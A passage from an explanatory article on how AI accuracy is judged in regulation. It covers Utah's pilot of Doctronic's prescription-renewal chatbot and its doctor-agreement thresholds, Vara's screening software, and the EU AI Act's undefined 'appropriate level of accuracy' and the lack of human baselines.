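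Changes to the software could weaken even this evidence. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would help patients by reducing needless referrals, but it would probably also let through some renewals that a doctor should have stopped. If the company makes this change after the 250 cases are reviewed, those cases will have come from a more cautious program than the one in use.

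Utah does address responsibility. Each prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, patients keep their right to sue, and the company must have malpractice insurance or insure itself. Mello had criticized the original contract for not making clear who would be accountable for injuries, and officials later told the board they had updated the terms to clarify liability.

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so the chatbot was supporting decisions, not making them alone. Its agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the state extended it. By October 6, the state had approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). For pilots that start new treatments, Utah requires doctors to agree with the AI at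 least 95% of the time before they stop reviewing prescriptions in advance. Doctronic's chatbot doesn't have to meet that standard. If it did, it would fail with the 91% figure and pass with the 97% one, so the result would depend on how the state counted second opinions.

Vara's software has much better evidence behind it than Doctronic's chatbot, including biopsy results and data from hundreds of thousands of patients. An advantage of Utah's approach is that doctors can correct the mistakes they notice while the state gathers evidence. For renewals, a good next step would be to compare the health of patients who renewed through the chatbot with that of similar patients who renewed through a doctor. That would measure the harm that worries the licensing board, which agreement between a chatbot and a company's doctors doesn't measure.

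### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of decisions, whereas Utah and Vara each deal with a single narrow one. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include programs that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Providers must state a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in its instructions. If a system keeps learning after its release, providers must also guard against feedback loops, in which its own biased output becomes its training data.

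The Act doesn't define an appropriate level of accuracy. A single number would make little sense, since being right 90% of the time might be excellent for predicting who will repay a loan but terrible for reading names on passports. So the Act leaves the details to technical standards and the provider's own risk assessment, and calls for the European Commission to encourage better ways of measuring accuracy.

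Article 15 also does not mention human performance. The Act's preamble ties the appropriate level of accuracy to a system's purpose and to the state of the art, roughly what good systems can currently do. Suppose recruiters wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, an employer's program wrongly rejects 8%, and the best programs on the market wrongly reject 2%. The employer's program makes fewer errors than the recruiters, but a regulator could still call its accuracy inappropriate. If the best available program wrongly rejected 15%, its provider could argue that it met the state of the art, even though applicants would be better off with the recruiters.

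That second result is a real gap, and a human baseline would help close it. The provider could measure how often recruiters and the program each wrongly reject qualified people from the same pool, and publish both rates. But the provider would first have to decide which applicants were qualified, and Article 15 gives no guidance on that either.
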